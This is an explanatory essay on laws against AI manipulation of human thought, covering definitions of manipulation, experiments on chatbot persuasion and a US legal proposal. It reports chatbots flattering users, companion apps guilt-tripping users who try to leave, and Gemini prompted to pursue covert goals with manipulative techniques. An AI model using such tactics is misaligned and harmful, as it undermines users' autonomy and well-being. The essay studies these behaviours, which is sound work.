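# Laws against the manipulation of human thought by generative AI, and for the protection of human values

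## Manipulation, autonomy and values as the law understands them

Generative AI systems are programs that produce text, speech or images in response to a user. The most familiar are chatbots such as ChatGPT. They run on large language models, which have learned from huge quantities of writing how a text is likely to continue. People use chatbots to draft letters and look things up, and increasingly for things they used to seek from other people, such as financial advice, political argument or company. Chatbots influence the people who use them in these ways. Most of that influence is harmless or welcome, and laws against AI manipulation are meant to address the rest. The European Union has banned some of it, New York has a law on chatbots, Chile protects the mind in its constitution, and a lawsuit in the United States has tested whether free speech protects a chatbot's output. Each of these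 requires some idea of what manipulation is, and lawyers and philosophers do not agree on one.

Manipulation has no body of law comparable to those on force and deception, as the Harvard legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015). Criminal law and the law of civil wrongs deal with force. Fraud has long been grounds for a lawsuit, and in the United States the Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive trade practices. Sunstein's explanation is that manipulation is everywhere, in advertising and election campaigns but also in friendships and families, that it often does little damage, and that the drawbacks of a general ban, including conflict with freedom of expression, would outweigh its benefits. He thinks the case for legal action is stronger when manipulators act for their own gain and when they succeed in bypassing the other person's judgement.

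### Persuasion, coercion, deception, manipulation

The American law professor Helen Norton distinguishes four kinds of influence, which the legal scholar Inyoung Cheong applies to AI in *Manipulative Technologies, Privacy, and Free Speech Values*. Persuasion openly appeals to a person's power to decide. Coercion is also open, but it works through pressure that the person recognizes. Deception relies on false representations of checkable facts. Manipulation, which need not involve any false statement, covertly exploits a listener's emotional or cognitive weakness to steer their decision to the speaker's advantage.

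*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives an example of how close persuasion, coercion and deception can be. The manager of a car dealership wants her sales staff to stay late. She can tell them that shoppers come later on summer evenings, so there are commissions to earn, or she can offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion, since the staff can weigh what she says and still go home. If she threatens to fire them, she coerces them, unless she lacks the authority to do it, in which case she deceives them.

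Susser and colleagues distinguish manipulation from other kinds of influence by the fact that it is hidden. A person with a gun to their head still understands the situation and makes the decision, however bad the options, whereas someone under a hidden influence acts without knowing why. They give the example of a drinker who loves martinis and ought to abstain. If friends parade martinis in front of her, she may give in, but she can see what they are doing and resist. If other friends quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will come across them, and she stays sober as a result, they have manipulated her, even though the articles may be accurate and she is better off by her own standards. They say much the same of a campaign in which Minnesota told its residents that 90 per cent of them paid their taxes. The figure was true, but the message was still plausibly manipulative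 if its purpose was hidden.

Sunstein instead considers an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Manipulation is therefore a matter of degree, with subliminal advertising at one end and a road sign warning of deer at the other. An example in between is a health official who says that skipping some precaution will triple the risk of dying from heart disease, when the risk rises from one in 100,000 to three in 100,000. The statement is correct, but the official has chosen the more frightening wording over the more informative one. Sunstein counts that as mild manipulation, possibly justified if it saves lives.

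Both sides raise fair objections. Sunstein doubts that anyone can say exactly what must not be hidden, such as whether a government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues reply that smokers can guess why the pictures are there. The influence would be hidden only if that guess were wrong, for instance if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to drive people from smoking to drinking. They object in turn to the word "sufficiently" in Sunstein's definition, because it doesn't settle how much reflection one person owes another, which is a question of values. This vagueness is less damaging than it sounds, because courts apply standards like "reasonable" every day. But it matters for a ban with heavy fines, because a company will want to know beforehand whether its conduct is prohibited.

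### The open guilt trip

The definitions differ most clearly over guilt. In one test case from Sunstein's later book, *Manipulation*, a father wants his adult child to visit him in a remote part of California. Without lying or concealing anything, he points out that he raised the child, that it was not always fun, and that he may not live much longer.

Susser and colleagues would not call this open appeal to guilt manipulation. In their view, a person who knows that someone is working on their guilt either cannot resist, which makes it coercion, or can resist but doesn't, in which case a bad reason has moved them. Norton's definition also requires covertness, so it excludes the appeal too. The philosopher Anne Barnhill does count blatant guilt trips as manipulation, because she defines it as influence that makes someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of what they should be, usually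 against that person's interest. Sunstein's test depends on how much room the appeal left for thought, so its openness does not settle the matter. Ordinary usage seems to support Barnhill, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists inducing guilt among the tactics that people commonly call manipulative, though it adds that this may not be manipulative if the guilt is deserved.

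The distinction between being unable to resist and being free to resist also seems too simple for pressure that returns every evening. People can be fully aware of the pressure and still get worn down by it.

How regulators define manipulation affects what they look for. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, imagines a digital health assistant that looks through a user's recent purchases and says "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal". A regulator who believes that manipulation has to be hidden will inspect what the company conceals and may overlook the remark, while one who believes that open social pressure can be manipulative will read the assistant's messages and flag it. Klenk compares definitions to searchlights, which illuminate some things and leave others in the dark, and he expects different definitions to lead to different products.

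### Autonomy, harm and human values

The usual objection to manipulation is that it damages autonomy. Cognitive autonomy is a person's ability to form beliefs, values and decisions by their own reasoning. Nobody is free from all influence, so autonomy cannot require that. Susser and colleagues borrow a more modest idea from the philosopher Joseph Raz, for whom an autonomous person is part author of her own life. Other people shape her, but she ultimately decides for her own reasons, and manipulation takes that ability away.

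Sunstein's second objection is that manipulation tends to leave people worse off, because they generally know more about their own situation and tastes than a manipulator does. He likens a self-interested manipulator to a thief. The two objections support different laws. An objection based on autonomy gives the law reason to step in even when the victim has lost nothing else, while one based on welfare requires someone to show that the victim was left worse off.

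*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) distinguishes process harm, the attempt to get around a person's reasoning, from outcome harm, a change of belief or behaviour that goes against the person's interests. Manipulation, as the paper defines it, always involves process harm but only sometimes outcome harm. The researchers note that the EU's AI Act focuses mainly on outcomes. They measure both kinds of harm, partly because damage too small to notice in one person may add up across a society.

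When lawmakers and scholars speak of the human values that AI must respect, they usually mean autonomy along with goods such as privacy, diversity, equity and well-being. Klenk's point about definitions applies to these values too, because someone has to spell out what a value requires before engineers can comply with it. "Respect autonomy" might mean disclosing that a chatbot serves a commercial purpose, or it might mean that the chatbot should never plead with anyone.

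### How influence gets into a chatbot

Cheong finds opportunities for manipulation at four stages of a generative system: data creation, model training, adaptation of the model by other companies, and answer generation.

A language model picks up patterns from the text it is trained on, including bad ones, even if nobody intends it to. *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy* (Cheong, 2024) cites research in which ChatGPT reproduced gender stereotypes across six languages, with the woman cooking and the man going to work.

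Developers then usually refine the model with human feedback. People rate its answers, and further training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. People enjoy hearing that they are right, so this training leads to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and mirror their opinions.

The company that deploys the model adds its own instructions, typically in a system prompt, a text that the model receives before the conversation starts and that users normally do not see. A system prompt can give the chatbot a name and a cheerful tone, but it can also give it a hidden purpose. In experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, one prompt gave the model a covert goal and told it to pursue the goal with specific manipulative techniques. Another gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive or invent misinformation. The researchers could switch between the two conditions by changing the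 prompt, without retraining the model.

Finally, users tell chatbots about their plans and fears in conversation, often freely, and a system with memory can draw on those confidences weeks later. Cheong worries most about people who think out loud with a chatbot, because it can influence ideas that are still half-formed. Users keep more distance from a search engine or a social media feed.

When many people shape a chatbot's behavior, it can be hard to say who manipulated the user. Suppose a companion chatbot, one that maintains a social or emotional relationship with its user, begs people not to log off. Its training data included many tearful farewells from novels, raters preferred warm answers, and the deploying company asked for an affectionate character who keeps the conversation going. Each contribution is fairly ordinary, and no one wrote messages to make users feel guilty about leaving.

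Laws that require an intention to manipulate are hard to apply when an AI system influences people in ways nobody intended, and the standard definitions of manipulation do require intention. Susser and colleagues say that the influence must be intentionally hidden, and Sunstein says that there is no manipulation without an intentional manipulator. Cheong instead defines AI manipulation as subtle and covert influence by an AI system on a user's thoughts, decisions or beliefs, without the user's full awareness, whether or not anyone intended it. This definition covers unintended manipulation, but it could also cover a large share of ordinary use, because hardly anyone is fully aware of how a helpful answer affects them. Klenk warns that very broad conceptions overburden designers with requirements.

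Susser and colleagues offer something in between, although for a different reason. They observe that manipulation is a "success concept". To show that a man lied, one can look at what he said, but to show that he deceived someone, one must also show that the other person believed him. Manipulation likewise depends on what happened in the target's mind, and evidence of that is often out of reach. They therefore concentrate on manipulative practices, which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. In the case of the chatbot that begs, a court would then ask what the company should have known, which is a question courts are used to. The company may never have wanted the chatbot to make users feel guilty, but it should have known about the manipulation if its own logs show the pleading and show users staying longer because of it.

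### Four legal routes

Lawmakers can address manipulation in four ways. A right lets people make a claim against anyone it binds who interferes with their minds. A prohibition forbids a defined practice, normally with a regulator to impose penalties. A design duty requires companies to build or run their systems in a certain way before anything goes wrong. Liability lets an injured person sue for compensation.

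In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, Sunstein (2025) supports a moral right against manipulation but fears that a legal one would be vague and overbroad, so he would rather begin by prohibiting the most egregious practices. In *Regulating Manipulative Design Is Not Preempted by CDA 230 or the First Amendment*, Frischmann and Ormerod (2026) argue that US states have considerable room to regulate how platforms design their products.

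### Two invented examples

Two invented cases make it possible to compare laws on the same facts. Neither describes a real person or company.

In the companion example, an adult woman uses a companion chatbot that answers her goodbyes with guilt appeals and pleading. Over four months she pays an extra 1,200 euros, withdraws from her friends, and is diagnosed with depression. At least the chatbot's behaviour has real precedents. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports that popular companion apps answered goodbyes with guilt appeals.

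This is a strong case of manipulation on Sunstein's test, because the appeal comes just when she has decided to leave and gives her nothing to reflect on except the chatbot's supposed feelings. The hidden-influence account is harder to apply here than to the father's guilt trip, because only part of the influence is open. She can read the pleading, but she may not realise that it serves a business which, like many companion apps, earns more the longer its users stay. That motive resembles the bribe behind the cigarette warnings. If she comes to believe that the chatbot will suffer without her, there is arguably deception as well. The harm is clear, but it is hard to tell what caused it, because depression can also lead a person to withdraw from friends and spend more time with a chatbot.

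In the opinion example, a provider tunes a general-purpose assistant to favour one side of a tax question. Every statement the assistant makes is true. A million users move three points on a 100-point scale of opinion, and no one loses money or health. The shift is small for one person, but if the users had started evenly spread along the scale, about 30,000 of them would have crossed the midpoint.

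In this case, unlike the last, Susser and colleagues' definition applies more clearly than Sunstein's. If the provider doesn't disclose the tuning, it is a clear candidate for manipulation under their definition. This is also the area where they most want protection, because they hold that autonomy matters more in political decisions than in shopping. Sunstein finds it hard to complain of manipulation when someone is only providing facts, though he makes an exception for disclosures that fix people's attention on one aspect of a question. If the provider announces the slant, the assistant resembles a newspaper with a known editorial line, and most people would call that persuasion. Either way, there is no outcome harm of the kind courts are used to, since none of the million users could produce a bill or a medical record as evidence.

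## Experiments on how far chatbots change minds and behaviour

Most experiments on AI persuasion follow the same plan. Participants rate how far they agree with a statement, usually from 0 to 100. They then talk to a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and rate the statement again. A control group has a neutral chat or no conversation at all. Researchers assign people to the groups at random, so they can attribute the difference between the groups' average final ratings to the persuasive chatbot. An effect of five points means that people who talked to that chatbot ended up, on average, five points closer than the control group to the view it promoted.

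### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports three experiments in which adults in the United Kingdom held more than 91,000 conversations with 19 language models about 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, shifted opinions by about nine points in conversation, compared with six points for a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained.

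The researchers mainly wanted to know where this persuasiveness comes from. They compared large models with small ones, gave some models extra training in persuasion, varied the instructions, and told some models about the person they were talking to. Hackenburg and colleagues report how much each change added to the effect:

| Change | Effect without it (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
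| Sending the most persuasive of several drafts (open models) | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Sending the most persuasive of several drafts (commercial models) | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Information about the user | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The gain from computing power is projected from the trend across all the models, and the researchers found no reliable trend among commercial models alone. Post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable product, seems to matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points, which the researchers attribute to post-training.

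To train models specifically for persuasion, the researchers used a second model, trained on earlier conversations, to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 drafts and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about six points to about nine, level with the older GPT-4o. A law that covers only the largest developers could therefore miss some persuasive chatbots, although the model that chose the replies here was a version of GPT-4o.

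Personalisation added surprisingly little, given how much people worry about it. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that messages tailored to the recipient were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Interactive messages had no clear advantage either, which conflicts with the result for GPT-4o. The evidence on tailoring is also mixed. Akbulut and colleagues point to earlier work in which tailored messages were more persuasive, and they suspect that some of the disagreement arises because researchers define personalisation differently.

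Giving people facts and evidence was the most persuasive of the eight strategies. Two techniques from political campaigning, moral reframing (presenting an issue in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (listening at length and with sympathy), did worse than simply instructing the chatbot to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

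An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, rated 81 per cent of those claims accurate overall. For the newer GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate when it was instructed to use facts, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training, instructions and personalisation would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start, and that almost 30 per cent of the claims would be inaccurate.

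When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, its claims became less accurate and it was no more persuasive. Chatbots' errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims than the reason they persuade. If that is right, a law against false statements would protect people from misinformation, but chatbots would keep most of their persuasive power.

### Voters and candidates

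Changing minds about presidential candidates may be harder, since voters often have firm views about them. Before the 2024 US election, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025) explain in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by two to three points, and about a third of that increase remained a month later.

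The chatbots had more effect on opponents than on supporters. According to the news site AIhub, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements in earlier elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters by 1.5 points. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposition voters moved by about ten points. Effects also reached double digits in Massachusetts, in an experiment on a ballot measure about psychedelic drugs. The effects may have been smaller for the presidential race because Americans had already heard most of the arguments about Harris and Trump.

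These chatbots had instructions to stick to the facts, and most of their claims were accurate. But in every country, those supporting right-leaning candidates made more false claims than those supporting left-leaning ones. A provider could therefore spread political misinformation unevenly without meaning to.

The comparison with advertising needs care because an advertisement takes seconds and reaches people who did not ask for it, whereas these participants had agreed to a conversation. They also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the attempt was at least open. Vargiu and Nai point out that in a real campaign, people can ignore a chatbot, and many other messages compete for their attention.

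### Chatbots against professional persuaders

Campaigns have always employed persuasive people, so a legislator might ask whether persuasion by AI is anything new. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with several kinds of human persuader. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were writing to a human or a machine.

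The AI models shifted opinions on British policy questions by about 14 points. Ordinary participants from a survey site shifted them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the best performers in a persuasion tournament by 7.2. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, reached only 8.3 points even though they had chosen the topics, had paid time to research them and could win up to £1,000. After they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, they reached 9.7.

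The advantage seems to come from speed. The AI typically replied with 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

Talking to an AI also changed how much people gave to charity, at least for small sums. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years increased it by about 7 pence.

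Most of the change in opinion did not last. The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, in a follow-up they had not registered in advance. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, people who had talked to the AI gave no more than others when they received a new bonus four and a half months later.

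Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no relation to whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. A regulator that relied on user complaints to find inaccurate chatbots would miss most of them.

### Influence without an argument

In all of these experiments the chatbot openly argued a case. In an earlier study, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues tested a less obvious form of influence. They asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a language-model writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant influenced both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards, even though they had not asked for anyone's opinion.

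Most of the later experiments described here use conversation instead, though the chatbots are not always told to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that political exchanges with general-purpose chatbots can shift people's views. In one of these studies, nobody had prompted the chatbots to persuade.

Chatbots' ability to persuade can also be used to correct false beliefs. In a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues, dialogues with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. A later paper by Costello and others found that language models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. A ban on persuasive chatbots would prevent them from correcting false beliefs as well as from spreading them.

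A chatbot's persuasiveness probably depends partly on how much people trust it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive in arguing against common misconceptions about economics when people thought it was politically biased. By contrast, according to Hackenburg and colleagues, researchers have not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. If both results hold up, warning users about a chatbot's political slant would protect them better than disclosing that it is a chatbot.

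### A developer's own test for manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to separate manipulation from other kinds of influence, which measuring persuasion alone does not do. They ran nine experiments using the company's model Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds, or chose between two food supplements. Afterwards they could act on their choice, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. The control group read cards that also favoured one side.

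In the policy conversations, another AI model searched Gemini's replies for eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. When Gemini was told to use them, 30.3 per cent of its replies contained at least one. When it was given only a goal and a warning not to deceive, 8.8 per cent did.

Gemini changed more minds on policy than the cards did, but instructing it to manipulate people made it no more effective. On investments, the version instructed to manipulate was better at strengthening opinions people already held, but not at reversing them. On supplements, it was better at reversing people's preferences, while the version without those instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening them. Opinions changed less in conversations that contained appeals to guilt or fear, and more in those that vilified a group of people. These are only correlations,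 so they do not show that guilt appeals backfire.

A law against manipulative techniques would therefore apply to different conversations from a law against harmful effects. Techniques are easier to measure than effects, because a regulator can count them in transcripts before anyone is harmed. But a low count does not mean that a chatbot has little influence. Tests also need to cover the places where people will use the product and the subjects they will discuss with it. Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States on most measures, and the experiments did not cover companionship or romance.

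The eight techniques also did not include flattery. DarkBench, a set of test questions that Akbulut and colleagues describe, tests chatbots' answers for flattery and for tactics to keep users engaged. Such a test can measure how often a model flatters, but finding out whether the flattery changed what anyone believed requires human users.

### When users say goodbye

A companion app can detect from a goodbye that a user is about to leave. De Freitas and colleagues first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Farewells appeared in 23 per cent of real conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12 per cent of those on the wellness app Flourish. Longer conversations were more likely to include one.

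The researchers then sent 200 farewells to each of six companion apps. PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai and Chai responded with emotional pressure 37 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. Flourish never did, which brings the average for all six apps down to 31 per cent. A companion app can evidently respond to a goodbye without pressuring the user, which matters for any law requiring companies to redesign their products.

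This audit used real apps, but GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each chat, which consisted of four exchanges before the goodbye. The most common form of pressure was fairly mild, a remark such as "You're leaving already?", which a friend might make out of politeness. Other replies were harder to excuse because they suggested that the user was abandoning the chatbot or described grabbing the user to stop them from leaving.

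To test whether such replies keep people chatting, the researchers had 1,161 people talk for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot called Jessie and then say goodbye. On average, people stayed for another 16 seconds after a neutral reply, 42 seconds after Jessie claimed to exist solely for them, and 98 seconds after Jessie said there was one more thing to tell them before they left.

Curiosity explained why people stayed after the "one more thing" message, but neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed. Anger led people to write more, though not to stay longer. In a sample of the conversations that continued, three quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, even when Jessie's messages were impolite.

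Another 1,137 people judged the replies without chatting themselves. Needy and coercive replies made them more inclined to abandon the app and to hold the company legally responsible. The "one more thing" message, the most effective tactic, had neither effect, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

In the companion example, the pleading is realistic, but the harm goes far beyond anything these experiments measured. The needy appeal added 26 seconds to a single chat with a chatbot that participants had just started using. De Freitas and colleagues allow that guilt might work better in a longer relationship, such as the four-month one in the example. No ethical experiment could set out to make people depressed, so evidence of that kind of harm would have to come from following users over time or from individual cases.

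### From an average to one person

All these effects are averages over groups. An average shift of three points could mean that everyone moved by three points, or that one person in ten moved by thirty and the rest did not move. Comparing one person's ratings before and after does not establish how far the chatbot moved that person, because people also change their answers on second thoughts or through carelessness.

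Suppose 20 people in 100 would change sides on some question anyway, and 30 in 100 do so after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot caused the change in at least ten of those thirty, but the experiment cannot identify them. If one of the thirty sued, these figures alone would not show that the chatbot had changed her mind. She would need evidence about herself, such as what she wrote to the chatbot before and after her opinion changed. A regulator acting for the public as a whole is better placed, since it may only need to show that the chatbot changed some people's minds.

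Even a proven effect may not be manipulation. People who change their minds because they have learned relevant and accurate facts are responding reasonably, and providing information was the most effective strategy in the political experiments. But the sheer quantity of information makes me hesitate to give a simple verdict.

No one can check thirty-seven claims in about a quarter of an hour, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may give people less chance to think of objections. If so, that would count towards manipulation on Sunstein's test. However, opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade quickly, and the AI's effects faded no faster than those of the human persuaders.

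### How realistic the opinion example is

In the opinion example, an assistant moves a million users by three points using only true statements. Three points is modest by the standard of these experiments. Chatbots instructed to persuade moved British opinions on policy by roughly 8 to 14 points, and moved even American voters by two or three. Using only true statements might not make the assistant much less persuasive, since accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion.

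The figure of a million users is harder to defend. Participants in the experiments were paid to discuss politics for around ten minutes with a chatbot that was trying hard to persuade them. Most users of a general-purpose assistant will seldom ask about tax, and some never will. The experiment by Jakesch and colleagues is closest to the example, because the influence was incidental to another task, but its participants still had to write about the topic.

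The shift in the example may also fade over time. If it shrank to the 1.9 points that remained after several months in the British experiments, about 19,000 users would still be across the midpoint, compared with 30,000 at first. But people use their assistants repeatedly, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave it to future research whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it. A three-point shift is therefore realistic for people who have just discussed the tax question with a slanted assistant. It is possible as a lasting average across a million ordinary users, but no experiment described here has demonstrated it.

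## A proposal to make human values enforceable rights in US law

In the United States, someone harmed by a chatbot usually has to find an existing law that fits the harm. In *Safeguarding human values*, Cheong, Caliskan and Kohno (2024) worked through five hypothetical cases in which AI damages something people value, and concluded that existing law would seldom help. They propose turning those values into legal rights, backed by safety rules and easier lawsuits.

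### Ten experts and five scenarios

The study began with a workshop of ten experts in law, computer security, machine learning and language processing, including Cheong and Kohno. They used an exercise from security research in which participants try to foresee how a technology could do harm. Each listed possible uses of generative AI, the people it would affect, the data it would need, and its good and bad effects. The authors sorted the answers into themes and settled on five values at risk.

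The paper describes autonomy as the freedom to make decisions and shape one's life according to one's own beliefs. Privacy includes control over personal data and over how others portray a person. Diversity suffers when models repeat stereotypes, and equity suffers when only some people can afford what AI offers. Well-being covers both body and mind. The paper leaves out intellectual property, which already gets plenty of attention, to focus on values that are harder to quantify.

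They then wrote a scenario around each threat. FancyEdu is an AI tutor that only a few school districts in Washington State can afford. By 2030 its pupils are far ahead in college admissions and later in income, and students from poorer districts sue the state. SecretEdu is free and teaches well, but it quietly cultivates distrust of LGBTQIA+ people, and some of its students attack people at a parade. Argumenta is a writing tool that online communities tune on their own posts. It ends up insulting particular people and exposing their private details. MemoryMate sells replicas of former romantic partners, and MemoryMate+ lets customers have sexual encounters with the replicas.

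A workshop of ten people cannot show how likely these scenarios are. They serve the same purpose as the companion and opinion examples. Three outside legal experts commented on the analysis, which the paper still describes as partly subjective.

### How existing law would treat them

For each scenario, the authors rated whether seven kinds of US law could hold the AI company to account. Of the 35 ratings, 26 are "unlikely" and the other nine are "maybe".

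The Constitution and civil rights laws are unlikely to help in any of the five scenarios. Defamation law might help the people Argumenta insults. Product liability, which makes companies pay for injuries from defective products, might help in SecretEdu and MemoryMate, where people are physically hurt. Privacy law is a "maybe" for Argumenta and both versions of MemoryMate. A claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which requires outrageous conduct, is a "maybe" for both versions of MemoryMate, as is a deepfake law for MemoryMate+ alone. The students without FancyEdu have no promising claim.

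Even these ratings are generous, because they depend on the assumption that Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online platforms from most claims over what their users post, does not cover generative AI. The paper gives reasons for this assumption, but if courts disagreed, most of the "maybes" would disappear too.

The main obstacle to a constitutional claim is the state action doctrine, under which constitutional rights generally bind governments, not private companies. If ChatGPT refuses to write something, the user cannot sue OpenAI for violating the right to free speech. For the same reason, the victims of SecretEdu cannot claim that a private company denied them equal protection of the laws. Civil rights statutes bind some private businesses, but mainly those that run physical places such as restaurants, so they probably don't cover an app.

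SecretEdu is the scenario closest to the manipulation of thought, and its victims' only plausible claim depends on the students' violence. If the students had come to distrust their neighbours without hitting anyone, none of the seven kinds of law would offer much help.

### Riley, Alex and the replica

The first MemoryMate scenario resembles the companion example. Riley uses the service to get over the loss of a partner, Alex, and talks to a replica with Alex's voice and mannerisms. Riley becomes obsessed with the replica and withdraws from other relationships. The family asks the company to deactivate the account, but it refuses, citing its contract with Riley. Riley develops severe depression and anxiety and is hospitalized after self-harm.

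A constitutional claim fails because MemoryMate is a private company. Civil rights law does not apply because nobody treated Riley worse on the basis of race, sex or a similar characteristic. Defamation law does not apply because the harm came from the conversations themselves, not from a false statement to other people. California's deepfake law concerns sexually explicit material, so it is relevant only to MemoryMate+.

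Product liability is Riley's best chance. Riley could argue that the design was dangerous, especially for vulnerable people, and that the company ignored a clear warning from the family. But according to the paper, these claims require physical injury, and Riley's only physical injury is from the self-harm. Riley would also have to show that the replica caused the self-harm, but the breakup itself might have caused it.

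Privacy law offers more protection, but the protection is for Alex. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act requires informed consent before a company collects voiceprints or facial geometry. People can claim damages in amounts set by the statute, including through class actions. The California Consumer Privacy Act protects the contents of messages and information about a person's sex life. Each law applies only in its own state, so Alex's rights depend on where Alex lives. The emotional distress claim is also effectively Alex's. Although the authors rate it "maybe" for both versions of the service, they argue for it only where the replica performs sexual acts without Alex's knowledge.

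The first scenario puts Riley's autonomy and well-being at stake, yet the clearest legal duties concern Alex's data. Cheong and colleagues think the privacy and deepfake laws work comparatively well because they specify exactly what companies must do, and because victims do not have to prove how badly they were hurt or what caused it. They would like the law to protect other values in the same way.

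### The proposed framework

American constitutional rights are mostly negative, meaning they stop the government from interfering with people. The proposal would add positive rights, which entitle people to something, such as education, essential services or a part in democratic debate. It suggests that when AI greatly extends the reach of people's voices, lacking access to it could amount to a loss of speech.

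Such rights would mainly help the students without FancyEdu. Under current law, those students would probably lose their suit against a state, even though the state action doctrine would not block it. In a case from San Antonio, Texas, property worth $29,650 per student supported suburban schools, compared with $5,875 in the inner city. The Supreme Court refused to treat education as a fundamental right, holding that its importance alone did not make it one. The Court also did not find the funding system irrational, because it did not completely deprive the poorer children of education. A positive right could change that outcome, but judges would then have to decide how good an AI tutor the state owes every child. It would do less about manipulation, where people want a company not to interfere with their thinking.

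The authors therefore also want courts to reconsider the state action doctrine. The framers, having just escaped British rule, saw government as the great threat to liberty. Today, the authors argue, surveillance and biased systems also let large companies limit people's freedom to form their own thoughts and preferences. An earlier draft, *Is the U.S. Legal System Ready for AI’s Challenges to Human Values?* (2023), argues that both governments and corporations should be accountable for protecting dignity, autonomy and privacy. Neither version specifies which companies the Constitution should bind or which constitutional rights they should have to respect.

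The Supreme Court has shown little interest in moving the boundary between state and private actors. As Willamette Law Online's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) explains, the Court decided, by five votes to four, that a private operator of public-access television channels was free to exercise editorial discretion, since running such channels is not traditionally and exclusively a government function. A commentary on the case from the Yale Journal on Regulation quotes other ways a private body can become a state actor, such as when the government compels its action or acts jointly with it. None of these conditions applies to a company that sells a companion chatbot. The same commentary suggests that the whole doctrine may be incoherent, but courts can still rely on it to dismiss a lawsuit.

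There are also reasons to keep this boundary. The Court said in the same case that it "protects a robust sphere of individual liberty". Pacific Legal Foundation, which defends property rights and had filed a brief in the case, quotes that line with approval in *A First Amendment win*. The article *State Action Doctrine* argues that constitutions exist to create and limit governments, which can then control private conduct through ordinary statutes.

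If the First Amendment bound a chatbot company as it binds a city council, users might claim a right to have the chatbot express views that the company finds hateful. Cheong and colleagues want the makers of Argumenta to prevent harmful statements, but some of these would be harder to prevent if the company had the duties of a government.

State constitutions offer a less drastic route. Chèvere-Lugo (2025) points out in *No State Actor, No Problem* that many of them declare rights without saying whom those rights bind. Courts in some states have enforced such rights directly against private parties. California's courts applied the state's constitutional right to privacy to university officials who had disclosed sensitive information, and an Illinois court let a woman seek damages from a company that refused to hire her because it wanted a man. Chèvere-Lugo wants more courts to do this, arguing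 that the nature of the right matters more than who violated it. A state could in theory add a right against manipulation to its constitution, but its courts would still have to decide what it forbade.

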